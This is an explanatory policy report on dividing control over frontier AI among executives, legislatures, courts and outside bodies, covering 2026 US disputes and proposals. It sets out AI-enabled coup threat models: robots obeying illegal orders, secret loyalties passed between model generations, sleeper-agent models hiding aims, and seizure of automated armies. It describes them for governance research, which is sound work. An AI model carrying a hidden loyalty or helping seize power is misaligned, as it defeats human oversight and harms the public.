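# Dividing control over frontier AI among government branches and outside bodies

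## What it means to share control over an AI system

A handful of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and governments have begun to use it in intelligence work and war. At each step, one organisation usually decides alone. The developer's managers choose what to train and release, and the agency that buys the system chooses what to do with it. Some lawyers and AI researchers want to split that control so that the most dangerous decisions also need the consent of a legislature, a court, an independent agency, an allied state or an international body. Each of these would hold a "key", meaning the power to block a particular decision by withholding consent.

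The proposals respond to an old fact of government, that rulers need helpers. A president who orders something plainly illegal needs soldiers, clerks and prosecutors to do it, and some of them will refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) opens with the political theorist Hannah Arendt's argument that even a totalitarian ruler depends on a secret police and its informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, since they would "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased". In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) repeated forecasts that such soldiers would make human ones obsolete within a very few years, which were wrong by at least half a century. People would also still have to build and maintain the robots, as the Hannah Arendt Center concedes, though they could justify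 their work to themselves more easily than soldiers who shoot protesters.

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, applies the argument to civilian government as well as the military. American soldiers and civil servants have their own duty to obey the law and lack many of the president's legal protections, so they have good reason to balk at abusive orders. By default, an AI system would not fear prosecution, worry about its later career or suffer a crisis of conscience. It could also do more damage than one wicked employee, because a single system could eventually do the work of a whole department. Its design would then matter at least as much as the choice of who runs the department. O'Keefe therefore proposes that Congress approve such systems case by case, much as the Senate confirms senior officials.

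Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by a group of legal scholars, adds some losses that are easier to overlook. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up, and an AI system built to keep secrets would not do so. When an agency completes thousands of automated actions in an afternoon, a judge has little chance to block them in advance. The scholars grant that AI has yet to transform the executive branch, and some of them would like it to do a great deal there. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025) argues that human limits constrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI removes those limits. Not all of them are worth keeping, since a clerk who can stall an illegal order can also stall a lawful one that voters asked for.

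Developers could try to restore these refusals by training them into the model. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asks Claude in its January 2026 constitution (a document that sets out how the model should behave) to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate power grab needs, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a legal commentary, likens this to the conscientious objection normally reserved for soldiers, doctors and pharmacists. But anyone who can retrain the model to remove the refusals, or who obtains a version without them, can still use it to help with a power grab.

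### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest account of how this could end in a seizure of power. It defines an AI-enabled coup as a takeover by one person or a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters, and it describes three routes to one.

The most direct way a leader could use AI to seize power is through an AI workforce loyal to him. Suppose a military buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, while other officials insist that they obey the law. Nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, and in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order. Human soldiers sometimes refuse such orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of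 AI* gives the example of various South Korean commanders in 2024. The robots wouldn't have to make up the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

Someone could also gain control of an AI system without open argument, by giving it a secret loyalty. A chief executive whose AI systems do the company's research could order them to make the next generation covertly loyal to him. Each generation could pass that loyalty on to the next, and the military could eventually buy a disloyal system that had passed every test. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide an aim until they can act on it. In April 2025, Forethought judged such deception basic and easy to discover, but it fears that detection will get harder, partly because auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing.

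A few executives or officials with exclusive access to the best system could use it to plan, persuade, hack into the army's machines or design weapons of their own. Forethought reports that a mild form of privileged access already exists under a recent executive order, which gives parts of the US government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Foreign enemies could exploit automation too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a successful cyberattack on an automated army can let the attacker command the army as well as disable it.

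All three routes assume AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, and the two that depend on loyalty also assume that governments or militaries deploy it widely. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes with only a company leader add up to about 8%, because a company would first have to overcome its own government. These figures combine gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feeling, so their ordering is probably more useful than the percentages. The ordering suggests that requiring a second party's approval matters most for the head of government, who commands the army. But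 one of the two most likely routes on nonplus's list is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. Requiring a second party's approval in the United States wouldn't prevent that, and it might help the autocracy if it slowed American development.

Shared control also works better against some of these dangers than others. Requiring two approvals for every large order to an autonomous force makes it harder for a leader to misuse a loyal workforce. A system with a secret loyalty would act without approval, so the remedy is to inspect it before anyone deploys it. Exclusive access ends only when other people can use the system too.

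### The decisions that could be shared

A body can have a share in one decision about an AI system and none in the next. The main candidates are:

1. Starting a large training run, the computation that produces a new model. A refusal here keeps a capability from existing at all, but the keyholder has to judge a model that nobody has been able to test.
2. Using the model inside the company that developed it. Developers do this for months before release, and it is the stage at which one generation of AI could tamper with the next.
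3. Releasing the model, to the public or to chosen customers.
4. Using it in policing, intelligence or war.
5. Changing its instructions, either by editing the document that describes how it should behave or by training it further.
6. Copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has them and enough computers can run the system, so one unrecorded copy can defeat most of the other controls.
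7. Shutting it down.

Government use of AI has already caused an open dispute. According to the University of Oxford (2026), the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 4 March 2026 because the company had refused to allow certain uses of Claude, including mass domestic surveillance. On 26 March, according to O'Keefe, federal judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction. Anthropic had some control over the use of Claude for domestic surveillance because it was the seller, though nobody had elected or appointed it to that role. Forethought considers companies badly placed for this role, in part because government contracts often forbid them to retain any data, so they cannot see what the customer is doing.

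### From a letter to a lock

How much a share of control is worth depends on its form. For example, a government might want an AI system to pick targets for criminal investigation. O'Keefe sketches a system that merges purchased data, camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications from across the government, looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and decides whether to recommend prosecution. It would probably find thousands of crimes that nobody knew about. A malicious government could also use it to investigate opponents and spare allies, and defendants find selective prosecution very hard to prove. In this example, the justice ministry would run the system, and a committee of the legislature wants a share in the decision.

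Notification is the weakest form of shared control. The ministry has to tell the committee about the system, either before or after switching it on. The committee can then hold a hearing or alert the press, but the first warrants may already have been issued.

Under a duty of consultation, the ministry must ask the committee before acting but may ignore the answer. The committee gains a delay of a few weeks and a written record of its objections, which a later court might find useful.

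Inspection gives the committee's experts access to the system itself. They could feed it pairs of files that differ only in the suspect's party membership, or check the logs to see whose names never come up. The depth of access matters a great deal. Forethought cites an experiment in which a team that could only query a model from outside missed its hidden objective, while teams with the training data found it.

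With a veto, the committee can prevent the deployment by refusing consent, but it has to work out what it is consenting to. If it approves the system as a whole, it never sees the individual suspects. A judge who signs each warrant sees the suspects one at a time, but not the allies whom the system passed over. The ministry could also change the instructions a week after approval and have, in effect, a different system, so a veto over use is worth little without a veto over changes. The committee also needs the right to inspect the system, or it can't know what it is approving. Inspection gives it less power to block than a veto does, but a committee with deep inspection rights and no veto may well do more good than one with a veto and a two-page summary.

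Joint physical custody is the strongest form of shared control. Custody means possessing and guarding the system itself, as distinct from authority over its use. The system would run only on machines that the ministry and the committee guard together, and only after each had entered its own code. This would stop a minister from getting a list of suspects in defiance of the committee, but it would also stop him on the night of a kidnapping if the committee's officer did not answer the phone.

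### Legal and physical keys

Every share of control short of joint custody can rest entirely on a law, treaty or contract. A key that exists only in such a document is a legal key, and someone willing to break the document's terms can ignore it. A physical key lies in the equipment itself, who holds it or where it is located, and the action fails without that key.

Legal keys have more force than they may seem to. O'Keefe would back his approval rule with civil and criminal penalties for officials who wilfully run an unapproved system and for vendors who wilfully help them, and the risk of prison would deter most officials. But these penalties work on the people whom AI might replace. A ministry with a hundred analysts needs many of them to go along with a crime, while a ministry with one AI system might need only two or three people. Legal keys therefore lose force as a state automates,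 unless the system itself refuses illegal orders or somebody backs the law with a physical key. Physical keys can also fail, because a guard can open the door or someone can use a copy of the weights stored in another building.

The power to start a system also differs from the power to stop it in what happens when a keyholder does nothing. If the ministry needs the committee's consent to start the system, the system stays off until the committee agrees. If the committee can only order a halt, the system runs until the committee acts, and a halt does not take back the warrants or the copied files. But the power to stop is easier to share widely. Several bodies could each be able to halt a system alone, while starting it required the consent of at least *k* of *n* keyholders (a threshold rule). For autonomous weapons, Forethought wants a hard-coded remote off-switch that works whether or not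 the neural network has learned to obey it. That is sensible against a coup, but less attractive if one nervous keyholder could shut off weapons that are defending a border.

### What Forethought recommends

A body with a veto or an off-switch still cannot use the system for its own work. Forethought therefore makes two separate recommendations, that more parties should have authority over AI and that more should have access to it.

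Shared control over an AI system would distribute authority at several levels. Inside a company, a strong independent board should oversee the executives, and employees should keep their influence even after AI could replace them. Several companies should develop frontier AI, because if there were only one project, everyone else would have no other developer to help check it. Countries could share decisions through a treaty like the Quebec Agreement, the wartime pact on the atomic bomb, or could just keep AI projects and the supply of computing hardware spread across several of them. Contracts between companies and governments should let either side veto particularly dangerous projects or deployments, and regulators could require approval in advance.

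Forethought finds contracts especially promising because they are relatively easy to arrange and cover a large part of the risk. It also argues that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself. But in its dispute with Anthropic a year later, the Department of War did not need to change the terms, because it could move against the company for insisting on them, and a court had to step in. Contractual limits therefore seem to need a second legal safeguard to back them up.

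A military could share control over autonomous weapons in two ways. It could keep its ordinary hierarchy and give each junior officer a small group of machines, so that a general who wanted a large force would have to go through human subordinates. Or it could let a large force act as one and require several people to approve its orders, with more approvers for bigger changes of objective and perhaps a court able to veto unlawful orders. The first design preserves the traditional check that using a large force requires many people's cooperation. Required approvals are a poor substitute for that check if the same head of state can dismiss all the approvers. Forethought does not specify how many people should approve an order or who should appoint them.

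On access, its starting point is that publishing every capability would do most to prevent exclusive access. Since some capabilities are too dangerous for that, it sorts them by kind:

| Capability | Who should have access, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Military | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing development and deployment |
| Cyber | First the people who secure critical systems, under monitoring by several parties, and others later |
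| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Strategy | Usually the public; where that is too risky, employees, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

Forethought would avoid a single national AI project unless other risks made one necessary. If a government built one anyway, Forethought would want legislative committees and courts to oversee it, ideally together with allied nations. It later urged that someone draft a plan for such a project in advance, because a crisis will probably lead to one and governments in a crisis use whatever plan already exists.

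Forethought is unsure which rules would work, and it accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of them while seizing power. But it argues that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who would never act without an easy opening, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. That seems right for contracts and boards in ordinary times, but much less certain in a war. Forethought also concedes that safeguards may slow a government's adoption of AI, which is a serious drawback if a democracy has to compete with foreign rivals to survive.

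The main disagreement is over who should have control. Defenders of a single chain of command would leave it with an elected executive who answers to voters. Others would give a share to the legislature, the courts, or outside evaluators and independent agencies (government bodies whose heads the president or prime minister cannot dismiss at will). Still others would give allied states a vote or set up an international body.

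## The case for one elected chain of command

The American president already commands the armed forces and directs the departments that buy AI, so the United States will have a single chain of command over government AI unless the law changes. Those who think this is the right arrangement include members of the Trump administration, the Republican Speaker of the House, lawyers who believe that the president must control the whole executive branch, and advocates of a government project to build frontier AI. They can accept that Congress passes laws and that courts hear cases afterwards, but they don't want individual decisions to need anyone else's approval.

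### One person to hold responsible

Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument in 1788 in *Federalist* No. 70, one of a series of essays defending the proposed Constitution. He thought that a single executive could act quickly and keep secrets, and that the public would know whom to blame for a mistake, whereas several people sharing the office could blame one another.

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose the president wants to use a frontier model to hunt for intruders in the electricity grid, but a five-member committee has to consent. The committee refuses and the grid goes down. The president blames the committee, and two of its members say they voted in favour. Voters can't remove any of the members, because none of them was elected. If the president had decided alone, voters would at least know whose mistake it was.

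The constitutional argument starts from Article II, which vests "the executive Power" in a president and makes him commander-in-chief. Supporters of the unitary executive theory, which is popular among conservative lawyers, take the first phrase to mean all of the executive power. On their reading, Congress can limit what the executive does, but it can't give part of the executive's job to someone outside the president's control. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in *Seila Law v. CFPB*, a 2020 case about dismissing the head of an agency, that the framers divided power everywhere except in the presidency and made the president answer to the people through regular elections. If an AI system did the work of a whole department, supporters of the theory would regard an outside veto over its orders as a veto over the president.

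Elections are a weaker check on Donald Trump than on a first-term president, since nobody can win the presidency more than twice. Voters can still punish his party. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the November 2026 midterms as a resounding win for the Democrats, but notes that Trump, who prefers light regulation, can veto any AI bill the new Congress passes. He also remains in command of the AI systems despite his party's loss.

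### China and the companies

The administration talks more about China than about the Constitution. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had asked for a slower pace or more oversight, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* also quotes Speaker Mike Johnson, who warned that the country would "lose the race to China" if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI. Johnson wanted Trump to call the companies' leaders to a meeting instead. He said in The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* that legislatures have a reflex to cover things in red tape.

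Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and now also Trump's AI czar, makes a more careful version of the argument in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). He says that falling behind would increase the risks from America's adversaries, including risks nobody has identified yet, and that being first would make those risks easier to deal with. If he is right, a keyholder who delays an American model for a month doesn't make anyone safer, because the dangerous capability arrives anyway, under someone else's control. That is a good argument against slow approval of every new model, but a weaker one against requiring a second signature on a few rare decisions, such as giving an automated army new objectives.

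Defenders of a single command also think that private companies should not overrule an elected government on defence. The Department of War took this position in its dispute with Anthropic, in which it wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In its view, the law already limits what soldiers may do, and an unelected supplier should not add its own limits.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had gone further in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would start its own superintelligence project by 2027 or 2028, and he thought it should. He argued that a company chief with sole control of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Public institutions had restrained the American military for centuries, he wrote, while the special arrangements for governing AI companies had collapsed when first tested.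 He was referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed its chief executive in 2023 and had to take him back within days. Private companies still build the frontier models two years after the essays appeared.

The argument against giving companies the last word is strong, because a company's veto depends on a contract and on its managers' consciences, and either can change without voters having a say. But the argument does not rule out a veto for the Senate or the federal courts, as defenders of a single chain of command need it to. Voters elect senators, and the president and the Senate together choose federal judges.

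### What the executive can do now

The administration has built up four instruments for dealing with frontier AI, and they give it less formal power than one might expect.

The most detailed is an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It tells agencies to design a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and the protection of secret networks, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and can work with the government to choose those partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government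 access to frontier models*. The order expressly declines to authorise any compulsory licence or permit for new models, so the executive can inspect a volunteered model early but cannot block its release. Since the test concerns hacking, a model that was dangerous only because it was very persuasive would fall outside the scheme.

In early August the government introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models before release, probably the framework that the June order had requested within 60 days. The Straits Times reported in mid-September that the review's terms were still unclear and that people in the industry doubted its force.

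The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. According to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, Trump signed it with six companies and called it a "constitution". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) described a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor might find something a company's managers would rather hide, but the accord doesn't allow the president or anyone else outside the company to stop a release.

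On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Clayton that coordinates the government's dealings with AI and reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The force has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government's role should be. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the force's reported charter includes the question of whether companies should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches. Trump has not said what powers the force has. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, complained that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. A later president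 could easily abolish the force.

### How the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline

None of these instruments lets the president stop a model. In June 2026 the executive stopped one anyway, using a law about exports.

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter about two models: Mythos 5, the company's most powerful, and Fable 5, a public version with extra safeguards, released three days earlier. The letter required US government permission before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Bloomberg). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the restriction covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody, presumably because it had no reliable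 way to tell which users were foreign. The Commerce Department therefore caused the suspension, although it had not ordered the company to cut off Americans.

The department relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and on a regulation about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog found the regulation an odd basis for an order that covered all foreign nationals, and noted that the letter didn't specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), calling the legal authority plausible and the facts murky.

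The department had already used private letters like this fairly regularly to tell American companies that they need a licence to export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security explains. Using one for a widely used chatbot was new. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of the House told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that this appeared to be a significant new use of his powers.

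The reason for the letter remains in dispute. The government said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and CNN identified the partner as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic replied that the method had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He insisted that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call, S&P Global reports.

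Commerce eased the controls on 26 June by letting Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter. Anthropic had promised to deal with security risks proactively and to work with the government on standards for future models, but neither side published the technical changes. Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which sounds a lot like the licensing that the president had declined to authorise in his order four weeks earlier. At the government's request, OpenAI at first released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, but it said that such oversight should not become the long-term default.

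A defender of single command could point to how quickly the executive responded. It acted against what it took to be a danger within days of Fable 5's release, without waiting for a congressional hearing. When it was satisfied, it reversed itself in less than three weeks. If Fable 5 had been helping foreign hackers break into American hospitals, most people would have been glad that one official could act on a Friday evening.

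But the episode weakens the argument from accountability. Voters can judge a decision only if they know what it was and the reasons for it, and the government published neither the order nor its evidence. The order also targeted a company that was already suing the Pentagon. Outsiders had no way to rule out that the Commerce Department acted out of spite, although the lawsuit doesn't prove that it did. Unity of command also didn't help the United States go faster. Critics complained that the shutdown had given Chinese developers time to catch up, which is the harm that Johnson expects from Congress. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants a statute to set out a transparent process with technical grounds for doing so.

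### What a national project would share

If the government built frontier AI itself, it could have a single chain of command and still put some limits on that command. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no position on whether this would be wise and asks how to make it safer. The advantage she sees is that a single project could set one standard for when to pause, whereas competing companies are tempted to relax their safety rules when a less careful rival pulls ahead.

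Two of her seven safety features clearly divide authority, and a third partly does. The rest would help people supervise the project or make better decisions about it.

| Safety feature | What it would do | Does it divide authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report dangerous capabilities and can dissent anonymously | No |
| Pause protocols | Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run, and the board decides whether it resumes | Yes |
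| Board oversight | A board can refuse larger training runs and new internal uses of a model | Yes |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work and another estimates the risk of catastrophe | No |
| Geopolitics division | Specialists track rival countries and plan for crises | No |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries keep a treaty on AI | No |
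| Automated research plan | The board approves limits on what AI researchers may do | In part |

The board would be the main keyholder. Congress would give it binding legal authority by statute, and its members would be civilian technical experts. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing them much like the members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons plants. The president nominates up to five members of that board, the Senate confirms them, and no party can hold more than three seats. The nuclear board can only make recommendations, but the AI board could refuse consent. The project's scientists would have to convince a supermajority of the AI board before they started a large training run, when the first stage of training ended, before anyone used the model internally, and whenever they wanted to give the model more access.

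The president could order a halt alone, but he would have to send the order through a designated person inside the project because the data centre would have no connection to outside networks. A junior engineer could also stop a run alone, for perhaps an hour before more senior people had to agree. Neither could restart training alone. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that letting junior engineers stop runs invites sabotage, but she accepts the risk because the first person to notice that a model is escaping control may well be junior.

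All of these keys concern whether the model is technically safe. Hastings-Woodhouse deliberately keeps the board out of decisions about using AI for strategic purposes, partly to stop the board from becoming too powerful, though she grants that the line is blurry. She also leaves the concentration of power outside the paper's scope. But a model that follows instructions flawlessly can still help a president spy on his opponents. The geopolitics division would have a plan for an internal power grab but no authority to stop one. This design would divide control over the decision to create a powerful system but leave the system's use largely to the president.

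### When the election comes too late

The argument from accountability depends on the next election taking place and the president obeying the result. If AI replaces the people who can now refuse unlawful orders, as Forethought fears, a president with enough AI systems that obey him could use surveillance to cripple the opposition before the vote, or refuse to leave office after losing it. Voters would then have no way to remove him, even though they would know whom to blame.

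Defenders of a single command point out that the American military has long had the firepower to seize the country and has never done so. Aschenbrenner credited this to courts, laws and generals who would refuse illegal orders, and he saw no reason to replace them with untested new bodies. State and local officials run American elections, so a president can't cancel one by ordering his own departments to do it. A new keyholder could also abuse its key, for instance by blocking a defensive system until the president granted it a favour.

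This reply mostly works today, because soldiers are still human and a president who lost an election could not stay in power without many of them. But an automated army would lack generals who refuse illegal orders, and a county clerk who counted the votes honestly couldn't make that army obey the result.

The case for a single chain of command therefore weakens as the government automates, especially for a few decisions: sending a large autonomous force into American cities, changing whom that force obeys, or turning AI surveillance on the opposition. A president could give up sole control over these and still decide alone how to defend the electricity grid. Some unitary-executive lawyers would resist even this limited sharing of control where military command is involved, but under their own theory Congress can limit in advance what the executive may do.

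## The case for requiring the legislature's consent

O'Keefe wants Congress to write some rules in advance to limit the government's use of AI, and he has argued before that AI systems in government should follow the law and not just instructions. But he doubts that rules are enough. Whoever builds such a system makes many choices about its training, tests and safeguards, and Congress can't foresee most of them. The law also has gaps that a clever AI system could exploit. Judging a finished system is easier than specifying beforehand everything that would make one acceptable. Similarly, no statute defines the good character that an attorney general needs, but senators at a confirmation hearing can examine how a nominee behaved in earlier jobs.

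This is why O'Keefe wants case-by-case approval, but only for the work in which abuse is most dangerous and hardest to undo.

### From a ban to a vote

Suppose the Justice Department wants to run the system in O'Keefe's example, which merges government data to find suspects. Under his proposal, Congress would already have passed a statute naming "Protected Use Cases", kinds of government work in which nobody may use AI without specific permission. He suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. Many agencies do none of these things and could carry on as before. He compares the ban to the Posse Comitatus Act, which forbids the use of regular troops for domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it.

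The ban would have two exceptions. Narrow AI, such as a program that only matches fingerprints, would need no approval, because it is unlikely to replace enough civil servants to matter. Departments could also develop and test any system without approval, because otherwise they would have nothing definite to show Congress. Congress would pay generously for prototypes, partly to attract vendors who might fear that it would reject the finished system. A test would be hard to define, however. A "pilot" that searched the real records of a million people and sent leads to the FBI would in effect be a deployment.

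During testing, the department would brief the relevant committees and ask which tests they wanted. A committee might ask the department to run the system on ten years of closed cases and check whether the system flagged one party's donors more often than the other's. The president would then send Congress a proposal containing the test results, a technical description of the models and safeguards, a list of who could use the system and for what, and the changes the department could make later without asking Congress again.

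Congress would then negotiate the terms. It might allow the system for large frauds but not for offences at protests. It could keep mortgage applications out of the data, limit the first year to two cities, and let the permission expire after two years. It could also make the permission void if any condition is broken. Finally, both chambers would pass an ordinary bill for this one system, and the president would sign it. The ban would still cover everything else, so the Department of Homeland Security would need another law to use the same software on visa holders.

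O'Keefe uses the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, as the model for civil and criminal penalties on officials and vendors who bypass Congress. The act is not a very encouraging precedent, since prosecutors appear never to have brought a criminal case under it. Federal prosecutors also work for the president, who can pardon anyone they convict. The penalties may deter vendors more than officials, because a company expects to outlast the administration and its lawyers worry about what the next one might do.

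### Why the default has to be a ban

The Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) is an obstacle to the simpler arrangement of letting the president deploy what he likes and giving Congress the power to cancel it. Congress wrote many such "legislative vetoes" into law during the twentieth century before the Court struck them down. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and an immigration judge allowed him to remain in the United States. The House of Representatives cancelled that decision by a resolution of its own, under a law that let either chamber do so. The Court held that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a law, which requires both chambers to agree and the bill to go to the president. Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought the ruling doomed nearly 200 other provisions. Two weeks later the Court also struck down vetoes that the two chambers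 exercised together.

O'Keefe doesn't mention *Chadha*, but the case explains the form of his proposal. After *Chadha*, Congress can cancel a deployment only by passing a law, which a president who wants the deployment will veto. The same happens with arms sales to foreign governments, which Congress has needed a law to block since 1986. In 2019 both chambers passed three resolutions to block sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate fell short of the two-thirds it needed to override him.

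Under a ban, the executive needs a new law before it can act, instead of Congress needing one to stop it. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, pointed out in a 1984 lecture that Congress could withhold an authority until it passed a confirming law, and so regain much of the power it had lost. The Senate's filibuster would make the ban even harder to lift, since most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate.

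| Rule | If Congress does nothing | What it takes to stop a system the president wants |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by one chamber (unconstitutional since 1983) | The system runs | A majority of that chamber |
| Law cancelling a deployment | The system runs | In practice, two-thirds of both chambers |
| Ban that only a new law lifts | The system stays off | A majority of either chamber, or 41 senators |

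The choice of rule determines who is harmed when Congress deadlocks. If Congress can only cancel a system, the system keeps running during the deadlock, and the people it watches are harmed. If the system is banned until Congress approves it, the Justice Department's investigators keep working by hand, and the victims of crimes that the system would have solved suffer instead. For domestic surveillance, the ban seems better, because Congress can approve a delayed system next year but can't rerun an election that the government won by investigating its opponents. A ban would be worse for defence against a fast foreign attack, but O'Keefe's list doesn't include combat abroad.

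Congress once imposed almost exactly this rule on a very similar system. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon began a research programme called Total Information Awareness, which aimed to find terrorists by searching huge collections of government and commercial records. In February 2003 Congress used a large spending law to bar any agency from deploying the programme until Congress had received a detailed description and passed a law authorising it. The ban exempted military operations abroad and foreign intelligence aimed wholly at non-Americans. President George W. Bush signed the spending law, since a veto would have blocked the money for much of the government. Congress never authorised deployment, and it cut off the programme's funds that September.

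However, a classified annex let some of the tools survive for foreign intelligence, and *National Journal* reported in 2006 that parts of the programme had moved to the National Security Agency under new names. If a ban covers a use of AI rather than a single programme, it is harder to escape by renaming a project. But somebody outside the executive still has to find out what the renamed project does.

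### Who would read the proposal

Few members of Congress could tell good test results from bad ones. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office (CAIRO) so that Congress would not have to rely on the executive's experts to judge the executive's systems. Its specialists would have security clearances and could examine classified proposals on secure computers and let members try out a prototype. They would run some tests themselves but rely heavily on tests by outside evaluators and the executive, so they would need to know how such tests can mislead.

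Congress once had a similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on new technology from the 1970s until 1995. The office was carefully bipartisan, but a new Republican majority still stopped its funding. CAIRO would have separate majority and minority staffs as well as a shared nonpartisan one, and the majority would get more money. This would give whichever party wins the next election a reason to keep CAIRO, though it could also lead to two rival reports on every system.

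Congress would also need to know how officials used a system it had approved. Forethought proposes a law requiring agencies to keep comprehensive logs of their AI use as federal records, and software that flags suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee. An AI system could be easier to supervise than a human agency in this respect, because it can record everything it does.

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh makes a more modest proposal that would give Congress information but no veto. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it as a guest post that doesn't represent the group's official position. Marsh proposes a joint select committee on AGI, a small body drawn from both chambers that would last two years. It would have its own expert staff, hold hearings and use subpoenas to get confidential information from the AI companies. Marsh argues that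 the existing science and commerce committees are huge and overburdened, and that AGI cuts across the work of nearly every committee. He also sees disagreement among members of Congress as an advantage, because giving a varied group access to AGI development makes it harder for a few people to control it unnoticed.

Such a committee could find out that the Justice Department was testing a system to find suspects, but it couldn't keep the system switched off. Its subpoenas would also work better on companies than on officials, because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute people who defy Congress.

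### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress has had one joint committee far stronger than this, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Congress created it in 1946, in the same law that gave a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, control of the atomic bomb. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five from each chamber could belong to the same party. The law required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", which covers plans as well as finished decisions.

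Joint committees usually study and report, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could also write legislation, and every bill mainly about atomic energy went to it. From 1954 it handled the bills authorising the Atomic Energy Commission's construction projects, and from 1963 those authorising the commission's whole budget. Some decisions, including agreements to share nuclear technology with other countries, had to be submitted to the committee 30 days before they took effect. The committee helped end Britain's wartime veto over the use of the bomb, and in 1960 its members inspected American nuclear weapons in Europe. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, in *Government of the Atom* (1963), thought it was probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

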